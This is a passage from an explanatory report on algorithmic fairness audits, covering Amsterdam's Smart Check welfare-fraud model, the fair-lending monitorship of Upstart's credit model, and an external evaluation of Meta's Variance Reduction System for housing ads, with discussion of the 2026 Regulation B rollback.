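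According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had to compare the model's results with caseworkers' results from an earlier period. If applicants had changed in the meantime, caseworkers might also have done worse in the summer of 2023. A stronger design would have randomly assigned applications to the model or to a caseworker.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with such a large bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating.

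### Why the correction did not last

Problem cases made up more than half of the training data but were much rarer among real applicants. The scores were therefore too high and the threshold too low, which is why investigations rose.

A rough calculation shows how large the error could have been. Suppose the scores were accurate for a population in which half of applications merited investigation, but the true share among applicants was 7%. A score of 0.56, the threshold, corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27. Adjusting for the lower share means multiplying these odds by 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075, which gives about 0.096. An application at the threshold would then have had about a 9% chance of meriting investigation, not 56%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

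The calculation assumes that problem cases looked the same in both populations, and that sound cases did too. This is doubtful because caseworkers had selected the training cases. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low and notes that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations but missed more applications that merited investigation.

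Neither the low threshold nor the lower share of problem cases explains the reversal of the nationality gap so easily. In the earlier calculation, equalising the false positive share left non-Dutch people with a false positive rate of 34%, against 26% for Dutch people. When almost nobody in either group merits investigation, the false positive share is nearly the same as the false positive rate. If those rates had carried over to the pilot, the model would have wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch people than of Dutch people, but it did the opposite.

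Another possibility is that reweighting overcorrected, and by chance the first set of test applications did not show it. But the gap between men and women also reversed, even though the city had not corrected for sex. The corrected model was still biased against men in the earlier test, so something other than reweighting must have changed the result for sex. The same cause may have affected the result for nationality.

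The applicants may have changed. The pilot took place more than a year after the last test application, and by then the 15 features may have related differently to sex or nationality. This would be the same kind of distribution shift that made chest X-ray models unfair at new hospitals. The city could have checked for it by comparing each group's features and scores in the two periods.

The people judging the flags may also have applied different standards. Experts re-examined the earlier applications without consequences for anyone, while enforcement staff in the pilot were handling real cases. A flag counts as wrong when an employee decides the application did not merit investigation, so if staff were quicker to clear women and Dutch people, the model would seem biased against those groups. That could also help explain why caseworkers' own mistakes had appeared to follow the same pattern.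 The city could have tested this by asking several employees to judge the same applications without seeing the applicant's name, sex or nationality.

Finally, the pilot was small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 22% more. That 2.2-point difference would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the difference would be 4.4 points with a margin of about 4, and chance would be a less likely explanation. The city and Lighthouse Reports also compared many groups, which makes it more likely that at least one gap would appear by chance.

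These explanations can all be partly true. The threshold probably accounts for much of the increase in investigations, but the reversal could reflect different applicants, different judgements or chance. The pilot was not designed to separate these causes. It does show that near-equality on one set of past applications was not enough to predict equality on the next set.

### An audit from a distance

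European privacy law prevented the city from giving journalists the applicants' individual records. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how Lighthouse Reports instead sent its tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The totals covered three datasets (the original training and test data, the 2021–22 applications and the pilot), with results for the model before and after reweighting.

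This arrangement allowed far more scrutiny than most public bodies permit, but Lighthouse Reports could not rule out incorrect or invented figures. It saw no sign of them, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports.

A more serious problem is that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The new figures still supported the same conclusions, so the direction of the large gaps is more reliable than their exact size.

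The totals also covered only one characteristic at a time, so they could not show whether the model put, for example, women with a migration background at a particular disadvantage. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned before the pilot that correcting for nationality could leave such groups unprotected.

### Back to caseworkers

The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that using an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That objection would have applied even to a model with no gap between groups.

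Bias remained in the process after the pilot stopped, because the city returned to the caseworkers whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Several weeks before the announcement, the city had accepted in its reply to the local court of audit, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm.

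In 2024, Amsterdam drafted a letter to its council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describing a plan for another pilot, this time without an algorithm. Staff would still check cases that raised suspicion but would also check people chosen at random, to find out whether bias affected the selection. A large enough random sample would let the city estimate how common problems were in each group, which it could not do from its old investigation files or Smart Check's flags.

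## A monitored lender: Upstart

Amsterdam could decide for itself how equal Smart Check's results had to be. US lenders had less freedom, because discrimination law could require them to replace an accurate model with a fairer one that served their business about as well. From 2020 to 2024, an outside monitor applied this legal test to Upstart, an online lending platform. The monitor found a fairer model, but it and Upstart never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

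### The three-step test

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means harming one group more than another through a practice that looks neutral, even if nobody intended it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) applies to credit in general, and the Fair Housing Act applies to housing-related loans. During the monitorship, federal agencies treated both laws as covering disparate impact.

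The monitor was Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm. In the second of its four public reports, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), it described the test for disparate impact in three steps:

1. Does the model put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage?
2. If so, does the model serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay?
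3. If it does, could another model serve that need with less disadvantage to the group?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the lender breaks the law by keeping the original model. In court, the lender must prove the business need, and the person suing must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

For the first step, Relman Colfax used the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of a comparison group. For the lender in the earlier example, the ratio was 0.6. Relman Colfax set its warning level at 0.90, stricter than the 0.80 of the four-fifths rule. It reasoned that developers can change an automated model and predict the effects fairly precisely, while an employer often can't do the same with a hiring test. A search is therefore worthwhile even when the gap is smaller, by its reasoning.

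A threshold also stops trivial gaps from blocking large improvements. Suppose an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The loss for women could otherwise rule out the alternative, but a threshold of 0.90 keeps it acceptable.

Relman Colfax did not adjust the ratio for differences in applicants' creditworthiness, because a credit score can itself cause a disparity that another score would reduce. A ratio below 0.90 was therefore a reason to look for alternatives but did not prove that Upstart had broken the law.

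### The agreement

Upstart uses machine learning to assess applicants for consumer loans, which partner banks and investors fund. Its model considers education as well as credit history. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders such as Upstart charged some people more for having attended a college that mainly served minority students. Upstart disputed this, according to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

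Before the monitoring began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted those incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. Relman Colfax tested the model only after these changes, so its results cannot show whether they helped.

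Upstart signed an agreement with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, on 1 December 2020 (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, *Auditing Agreement*, 2020). Upstart agreed to pay up to $1.75 million for the monitoring, but the payment could not depend on the findings. It also agreed to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. In return, the two groups promised not to sue Upstart under ECOA or the Fair Housing Act while the agreement lasted.

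This arrangement gave the monitor far better access than most outside researchers get, but little power. If Upstart refused a recommendation and did not change its mind within 30 days of being notified, the groups could end the agreement and sue over the alleged discrimination, but they could not ask a court to make Upstart adopt the recommendation. The agreement also barred the monitor from publishing Upstart's specific test results, which is why the public reports give thresholds but not approval ratios.

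### What the monitor could see

Upstart first used a machine-learning model to predict each applicant's chances of defaulting and of repaying early, which reduces the interest investors earn. A pricing program then turned the predictions into an interest rate. Finally, Upstart offered the applicant a loan if the rate was within a partner bank's limits.

The same difference in predicted risk can therefore lead to different kinds of disparity. A bank with a low maximum rate will refuse more high-risk applicants, while a bank with a high maximum will accept more of them and charge them more. For its first analysis, Relman Colfax used the limits of a large partner bank with the highest maximum rate, so the approval gap could have been wider at stricter banks.

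The monitor had data on individual applicants and could run alternative models through Upstart's pricing and approval software. It excluded applicants who failed every partner bank's basic requirements, to measure the effect of Upstart's model rather than that of the banks' rules.

Lenders outside the mortgage market rarely know applicants' race. Upstart estimated it from surnames and addresses, and the monitor used those estimates. Someone with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being white counted as half an applicant in each group. This can make a real gap between groups look smaller. The estimates for Native American and multiracial applicants were too unreliable to use, so the monitor did not test for disparities affecting them.

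### No close proxies, but an approval gap

Using a "close proxy" for a protected attribute can count as disparate treatment. Lawyers often take the term to mean a variable that improves predictions only or mainly because it correlates with the attribute. That is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "proxy".

Relman Colfax found no individual variable that seemed to be a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. The finding was least clear for age. In its third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the firm trained models to identify borrowers aged 62 or over from Upstart's variables. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.557, compared with 0.062 for random guessing. For sex, the improvement over random guessing was much smaller, from 0.649 to 0.748.

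The monitor tested whether the variables most closely related to age were useful only as proxies for it. It trained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older ones, with and without those variables. Removing them changed performance by a small but statistically significant amount in at least one of the two groups. Since everyone in a group was on the same side of the age limit, the variables must have carried other information too. Relman Colfax still recommended limiting how precisely the model could use some of them, such as graduation year, and Upstart agreed.

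These tests examined the model's input variables but not the combinations the model formed from them. Relman Colfax therefore could not rule out that the model had created a proxy by combining variables that were harmless on their own.

The approval gap was clearer. The approval ratio for Black applicants relative to non-Hispanic white applicants was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021 and again in the first quarter of 2022. The ratio was between 0.90 and 1 for women, and for Hispanic applicants in 2022. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also received somewhat less favourable interest rates in the 2021 analysis, but those differences were below the monitor's threshold of 0.30 standard deviations. In a joint statement published by Upstart (2024), the parties went further and said that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

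Upstart described the approval gap as an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequality, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitor agreed that such gaps were not unusual in credit models. That history may explain the gap, but the third question in the legal test is whether another model would narrow it.

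### The search for a fairer model

Relman Colfax searched for alternatives by trying many combinations of Upstart's existing variables and training settings. The search relied on model multiplicity, meaning that many models can predict almost equally well while approving different people. The monitor compared the results using estimated race, which was not an input to the models. The monitor ruled out any alternative that created a new gap below 0.90 for another group or significantly worsened an existing one.

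Upstart measured accuracy with an error score that combined default and early repayment, where lower is better. The formula and the original model's score are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a 10-point difference is a large or small share of the total error.

Upstart estimated the score by cross-validation: it divided its loan records into equal parts, trained the model on all but one, tested it on the part left out, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. The score varied from part to part. Relman Colfax calculated that with five parts, the average score had a standard error of 10 points, so if Upstart repeated the exercise on similar data, the new average would have about a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the old one and a 95% chance of falling within 20.

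The monitor decided to accept an alternative if its average error was within the 68% range of the original model, which it called the baseline. It concentrated on two candidates:

| Change from the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | improved | improved more, to at least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
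| Investors' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Model 4 brought every tested group's ratio to 0.90 or above, but its error was outside the 68% range, so Relman Colfax would not have recommended it. Model 2's error was within the range, and it would have passed even if the monitor had narrowed the range to about 5 points by using 15 test results, as Upstart did in its own comparisons.

Upstart earns a fee for each loan an applicant accepts, so its immediate revenue would have risen under either model. But the banks and investors that funded the loans would have earned less, and might eventually have moved their money elsewhere.

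These effects are calculated rather than observed in loans made with the new models. The calculation assumes that the baseline predicts every borrower's risk correctly, so any disagreement with it counts as an error by the alternative model. In a check on borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults, Model 4 by the smallest margin. Some of the additional borrowers might therefore be safer than the baseline predicted, which would make the real loss of profit smaller. But Upstart had repayment records only for people it had approved, so nobody could check this for those it had refused.

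Fairer approval rates could also harm borrowers if more of them received loans they could not repay. Relman Colfax found that Model 2 predicted default essentially as well as the baseline. Model 4 identified fewer of the borrowers who defaulted, but it also misclassified fewer of those who repaid.

Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so Relman Colfax recommended that Upstart use the same method on its current and future models rather than adopt Model 2 itself. Relman Colfax also had not run one of its own checks, a test of whether Model 2 would predict risk less accurately for another protected group.

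### A test on later loans

A small difference in accuracy on old data may disappear when a lender uses the models on new applicants. To test this, Relman Colfax trained a baseline model and a less discriminatory alternative on about four years of loans made before December 2018. It then compared them on other loans from the same period and on loans from the first quarter of 2019.

On loans from the same period, the alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse. On the later loans, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it beat the baseline in two of the monitor's five subsets of the data. Relman Colfax took this as evidence that differences within its range might not matter much in practice.

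It also warned that the test had serious limits:

- The baseline was a simpler model than the one Upstart used, because the full version had been trained on all of Upstart's borrowers and could not be tested fairly on some of them.
- The monitor had used data up to early 2021 to decide which variables the alternative should leave out. Information from the test loans had therefore influenced the alternative's design. The monitor did not know whether this had affected the result, or in which direction.
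- All the loans were again ones that Upstart had approved.

The test also covered only one alternative and one quarter of later loans. The result makes it plausible that a loss of accuracy will shrink over time, but it is too little evidence for a lender to count on.

### Two ways to compare accuracy

Upstart objected that the monitor's standard was statistically unsound and would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. The following invented error scores show how the two sides could reach opposite conclusions from the same data. They give the baseline a standard error of 10 points and make the alternative 4.8 points worse, like Model 2:

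| Test data | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 470 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 530 | 500 |
| Alternative | 474 | 495 | 505 | 514 | 536 | 504.8 |
| Difference | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4.8 |

Upstart's method compares the two models on each part. The alternative is worse every time, by similar amounts, and the standard error of the average difference is only about 0.4 points. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a consistent difference, so the alternative fails.

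Relman Colfax's method checks whether the alternative's average falls within the baseline's range of 490 to 510. The alternative averages 504.8, so it passes.

Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another. Some parts of the data are harder to predict than others, and comparing the models on the same parts keeps this variation from hiding a real difference. But with enough data, the method could lead Upstart to reject an alternative model over a real loss of accuracy that is too small for any investor to notice.

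Relman Colfax considered this a serious problem because developers choose a baseline for its low error score, so a fairer alternative will often score slightly worse. A lender that insists on equal accuracy may rarely or never adopt a fairer model, and its search for alternatives could become "window-dressing". The monitor also argued that when Upstart decided to use the baseline model, it had already accepted any result within that model's range.

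That last argument is less convincing. An investor who accepts that returns will be good in some years and bad in others has not agreed to a lower average return. The width of the monitor's range also depends on the number of test results used. It fell from 10 points to about 5 when that number rose from 5 to 15, even though the cost of an inaccurate prediction had not changed.

Upstart added that its business depended on making the most accurate predictions possible, because its investors were very sensitive to errors about risk. Some other lenders set a fixed limit in advance, such as a 5% fall in a standard measure of accuracy, so that the size of a tolerable loss doesn't depend on the amount of test data. Upstart had a similar threshold for ordinary updates, since it usually wanted an improvement of at least 1 point to justify replacing a model. A tolerance of 1 point would still have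 excluded Model 2.

The law did not settle how well a less discriminatory alternative had to meet a lender's need. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements ECOA, the test was whether that need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. Some courts required an alternative to be "equally effective", but the US housing department had declined to use that phrase in its 2013 rule. Relman Colfax knew of no case with similar facts and accepted that a court might agree with Upstart.

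The monitorship ended in March 2024 without a compromise. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the threshold of 0.90 for starting a search, and refused only the standard for deciding whether an alternative model was accurate enough. That standard largely determined whether a search would lead to a fairer model.

### Upstart's own debiasing method

Upstart told the monitor, Relman Colfax, that it had developed and deployed a search method based on adversarial debiasing. It said the method was efficient and could substantially reduce disparities. Relman Colfax did not validate the method or its results, partly because the monitorship was ending.

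Upstart planned to use the new method mainly when a group's approval ratio fell below 0.80, citing operating costs. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would generally use a more traditional search, but if the model also overestimated a protected group's default risk relative to its comparison group, Upstart would use adversarial debiasing to reduce that error. Relman Colfax recommended using the new method whenever the ratio was below 0.90, if Upstart found it effective.

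The public reports do not show whether the ratio for Black applicants was above or below 0.80, so outsiders cannot tell whether Upstart's rule would have triggered the method for that group. In the joint statement, Upstart maintained that its measures achieved the same fairness goals as the monitor's. The results of adversarial debiasing vary so much in published experiments that this claim needs evidence from Upstart's own loans, such as approval ratios and error scores before and after debiasing.

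### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, has since removed the main federal rule behind the dispute. It issued its final rule on 22 April 2026, with an effective date of 21 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the rule ends disparate-impact liability under Regulation B, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restricts special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit to disadvantaged groups on better terms.

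Upstart had proposed such a programme during the monitorship. It would have offered lower rates to some disadvantaged applicants, identified partly by where they lived. The monitor and the two advocacy groups decided not to collaborate on it or endorse it.

ECOA still forbids intentional discrimination, so a lender cannot use race or a close proxy for it in a credit model. But under Regulation B, it no longer matters whether there is a less discriminatory alternative to a model like Upstart's baseline, which has a wide approval gap and no close proxy for race.

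The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, a separate law, covers disparate impact. The Act applies to mortgages and other home-related loans, including those for home improvements, but it would not normally help someone refused a personal loan to pay off credit cards. The Federal Trade Commission, like other federal agencies, has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Cases are therefore more likely to come from private plaintiffs and states.

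State law can go further than federal law, but it faces challenges too. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. The Upstart search partly answers this argument, because neither Model 2 nor Model 4 used race to assess an applicant. However, the monitor used estimated race to choose between models, and a court might consider that race-conscious as well.

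Two lawsuits are challenging the CFPB's rule. Two non-profit organisations and two companies that help lenders test for discrimination filed the first in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. They argue that Congress intended ECOA to cover disparate impact and that the CFPB acted arbitrarily and exceeded its authority, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). Public Citizen announced that Relman Colfax is one of the firms representing them and that the plaintiffs include BLDS, which worked on the Upstart monitorship. The companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, since lenders that no longer fear disparate-impact claims may buy less testing.

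The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. The Legal Defense Fund, which had signed the agreement with Upstart, is among their lawyers. That day, Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing. If the rule stands, lenders making ordinary personal loans will have little reason under federal law to adopt a model like Model 2, even if it loses very little accuracy.

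## A field experiment on Meta's housing advertisements

Researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California tested a fairness system at Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. Unlike Relman Colfax, which could run its own models inside Upstart's software but could not publish the results, they saw only what an ordinary advertiser sees and could publish everything they found.

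Meta's Variance Reduction System changes who sees housing ads. It corrects delivery after Meta has trained the models that rank ads, so the evidence can show what a fairness target achieves but not whether better training data would help.

### The 2022 settlement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, such as adults in one region, and Meta's software decides which of them see the ad. The ad can reach some demographic groups more than others even if the advertiser's choices are neutral. Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect how ads reach different groups.

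In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act. It was the federal government's first algorithmic bias case under that law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The department objected to Meta's targeting options, to a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to the ad delivery software, alleging both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

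The two sides filed a settlement at the same time as the lawsuit, and Meta denied any wrongdoing. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta would stop using the customer-matching tool for housing ads and build a system to make the audience that saw each ad more closely match the audience eligible to see it. The agreement would last four years if the parties agreed on numerical targets, which they did in January 2023. An independent reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, would check the results every four months. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the department's consent.

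### What the system measures

The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw. Meta compares this audience with the people who received the ad's impressions (the individual times it appeared).

"Variance" here is not the statistical measure of that name. It is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience:

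variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Meta calculates it separately for two sexes and four racial categories. Suppose an ad has these results:

| Group | Eligible share | Share of impressions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| White | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 20 points, so the variance is 10%.

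This is close to demographic parity within the eligible audience. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), written by the Meta engineers who built the system, argues that this also amounts to equal opportunity if everyone who fits the targeting counts as qualified. The engineers chose the eligible audience as the baseline because it does not depend on the ranking software and because Meta already restricts how housing advertisers can target people. The baseline can still be unequal. If a landlord advertises only in a mostly white region, the system will aim for a mostly white audience.

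### How it adjusts delivery

Whenever Meta has space to show someone an ad, it holds an auction. An ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will act on the ad, such as by clicking, plus a score for the ad's quality. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta bids for them. The Variance Reduction System changes the bids during the campaign:

1. It counts the ad's impressions in batches by sex and estimated race, and adds random noise to protect privacy.
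2. It compares the totals with the eligible audience to find which groups have received too few impressions or too many.
3. When someone could see the ad, a model called the controller decides whether to adjust the bid. It receives the latest comparison and an embedding, which is a list of numbers summarising that person.
4. The auction goes ahead with the adjusted bid, and the system updates its counts as further impressions arrive.

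Meta trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose actions that earn a higher reward. The reward rose when impressions went to under-served groups and fell when they went to over-served ones.

Meta takes sex from users' profiles and, like Upstart, estimates race from surnames and locations. The controller does not receive an individual's sex or estimated race, so it can favour an under-served group only if the embedding contains some information about who belongs to that group. The system therefore relies on the kind of proxy that adversarial debiasing is meant to remove.

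### Targets and official results

The targets set a minimum share of housing ads whose variance had to be no more than 10%, and a lower minimum for 5%. They became stricter during 2023. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) covers January to April 2023, and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, they give these figures:

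| Measure | Target, early 2023 | Result, early 2023 | Target, mid-2024 | Result, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met separate, slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions.

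Guidehouse recalculated every figure and found no difference from Meta's. But it worked from totals that Meta supplied, so its check could catch arithmetic errors more easily than errors in the underlying counts.

It also tested the calculation on artificial data. The privacy noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. On average, then, the noise probably makes Meta's results look worse than they are. But it can badly distort the figure for a single ad. One artificial ad's measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs with identical impressions.

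Some ads would have met the target without the system, so meeting it does not show how much difference the system made. Measuring that difference required running the same ads with and without the system.

### The same advertisement, with and without the system

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's mitigation system by running each ad twice. They declared one copy as a housing ad, which turns the system on, and left the other undeclared. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers instead used six ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected delivery to favour Black women for the hair ad and white men for the golf ad.

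The researchers took names from North Carolina's voter records and uploaded lists of 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They targeted the two copies of each ad to different lists so that the copies would not bid against each other. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The researchers tested race and sex separately, running each of six ads three times per test, for a total of 36 pairs.

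Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who see their ads, but not their race. So for the race tests, the researchers chose only Black people from some regions and only white people from others.

They also had to estimate the eligible audience that Meta was using as its baseline, so they took the average delivery across all the copies with the system on, which was 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% male and 55% female. This is partly circular, since ads will tend to look close to a baseline calculated from their own results. But the researchers also checked how many people on their lists Meta had matched to real accounts, and the matched audience was 43% Black and 45% male. Because the two estimates are so close, the circularity probably had little effect.

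The system reduced variance by race, which was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system, which lowered it further in some of those pairs. If real housing ads are similar, many would meet the targets for sex without any correction.

### Fewer people for the same money

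The copies with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. Both figures reflect the same effect, because reaching 9.8% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. Averaging over many pairs can account for the remaining difference.

For the hair ad, Imana and colleagues also compared the number of people reached in each group. The ad reached fewer Black people and fewer women with the system on, as expected for an ad that had favoured them, but it rarely reached more white people or men. In four of the six pairs, it reached fewer people in both groups, an extreme form of levelling down. In another pair, it reached far fewer people in one group without a matching gain in the other. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The original miscalculated the results for men, but the correction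 did not change the conclusions.

The targets allow this because they count impressions, not people, and set no minimum for either. Suppose the eligible audience for an ad is half men and half women:

| Delivery | Impressions, men | Men reached | Impressions, women | Women reached | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 500 | 400 | 320 | 10% |
| More repeats for the same women | 500 | 420 | 500 | 320 | 0% |
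| Fewer impressions for men | 400 | 340 | 400 | 320 | 0% |
| Fewer impressions for everyone | 350 | 300 | 350 | 280 | 0% |

All three changes eliminate the variance without showing the ad to any additional women. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached in each group and requiring that total impressions not fall.

Ebadolahi (2025) makes the same criticisms for a legal audience in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, and adds that the system does not cover disability, national origin or combinations of characteristics. The government's lawsuit had alleged discrimination based on disability and national origin as well as race and sex.

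### Small ads count as much as large ones

An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards the targets as one with a million, so Meta could meet the targets by correcting mainly small ads. To gauge the possible effect, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads from 2024, assuming that housing ads vary in size similarly. The target for race allows 19% of ads to exceed a variance of 10%. The largest 19% of the political ads received 79% of all impressions.

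The existence of this loophole does not show that Meta has used it. The official results for mid-2024 point slightly the other way. On race, 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions were within the 10% limit, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300. However, an ad with 1,000 impressions is still small, and privacy noise distorts the results for the smallest ads most. Guidehouse could settle the question by reporting the share of impressions that met the limit as well as the share of ads.

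### Was the extra cost necessary?

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5 each, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of one $20 campaign using Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person.

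This is good evidence that a more even audience can cost less than it does under Meta's system. It is weaker evidence for replacing that system with divided budgets. Equal spending does not guarantee equal impressions, so the two methods may not have been equally fair, which would make their costs harder to compare.

Meta also bars housing advertisers from targeting by sex, so it would have to divide the budgets itself, using each person's estimated race. That could lead to a claim like the government's in 2022, when it accused Meta of disparate treatment for classifying users by protected characteristics.

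### Meta's position and the limits of the test

Timmaraju and colleagues report that the system significantly improved Meta's fairness measure in live tests. That measure also counts impressions, so it could have improved even as the number of people reached fell. Meta's vice president of civil rights argues in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) that approaches to fairness in advertising are still evolving, and that the company could not wait for a consensus before acting.

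The outside experiment was small, with 72 ads and a combined budget of $1,440, and it covered only one state and two racial groups. None of the ads were for housing, and an ad for a two-bedroom flat may face different competition from one for shampoo. The two copies of each ad also went to different people, so other advertisers' bids could have affected one copy more than the other. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces that risk.

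The researchers could not see the bids or switch the system off directly. They inferred from public statements that declaring an ad as housing turned the system on. If Meta treats declared housing ads differently in any other way, the measured rise in cost includes that effect too. Meta could check this by running the same comparison on thousands of real housing ads and publishing the number of people reached in each group.

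### Job and credit ads, and the end of the settlement

Meta extended the system to US job and credit ads in October 2023 and announced that it would soon cover housing and job ads in Canada. The settlement did not require this, and its targets apply only to housing.

Imana and colleagues tested the extension with the hair ad. When they declared it as a housing ad, about 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users, compared with 55% to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit ad and 60% to 65% when they declared no category. Variance stayed above 10% for the job and credit versions. One ad shown to three audiences is too little evidence to establish how the system treats job ads in general, but the result suggests that Meta corrected less where it had no target to meet.

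The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Its web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists reviewer reports only up to December 2024. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since the settlement's four-year term ended. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's housing ads, but the settlement's targets and four-monthly reviews were due to end with that term.
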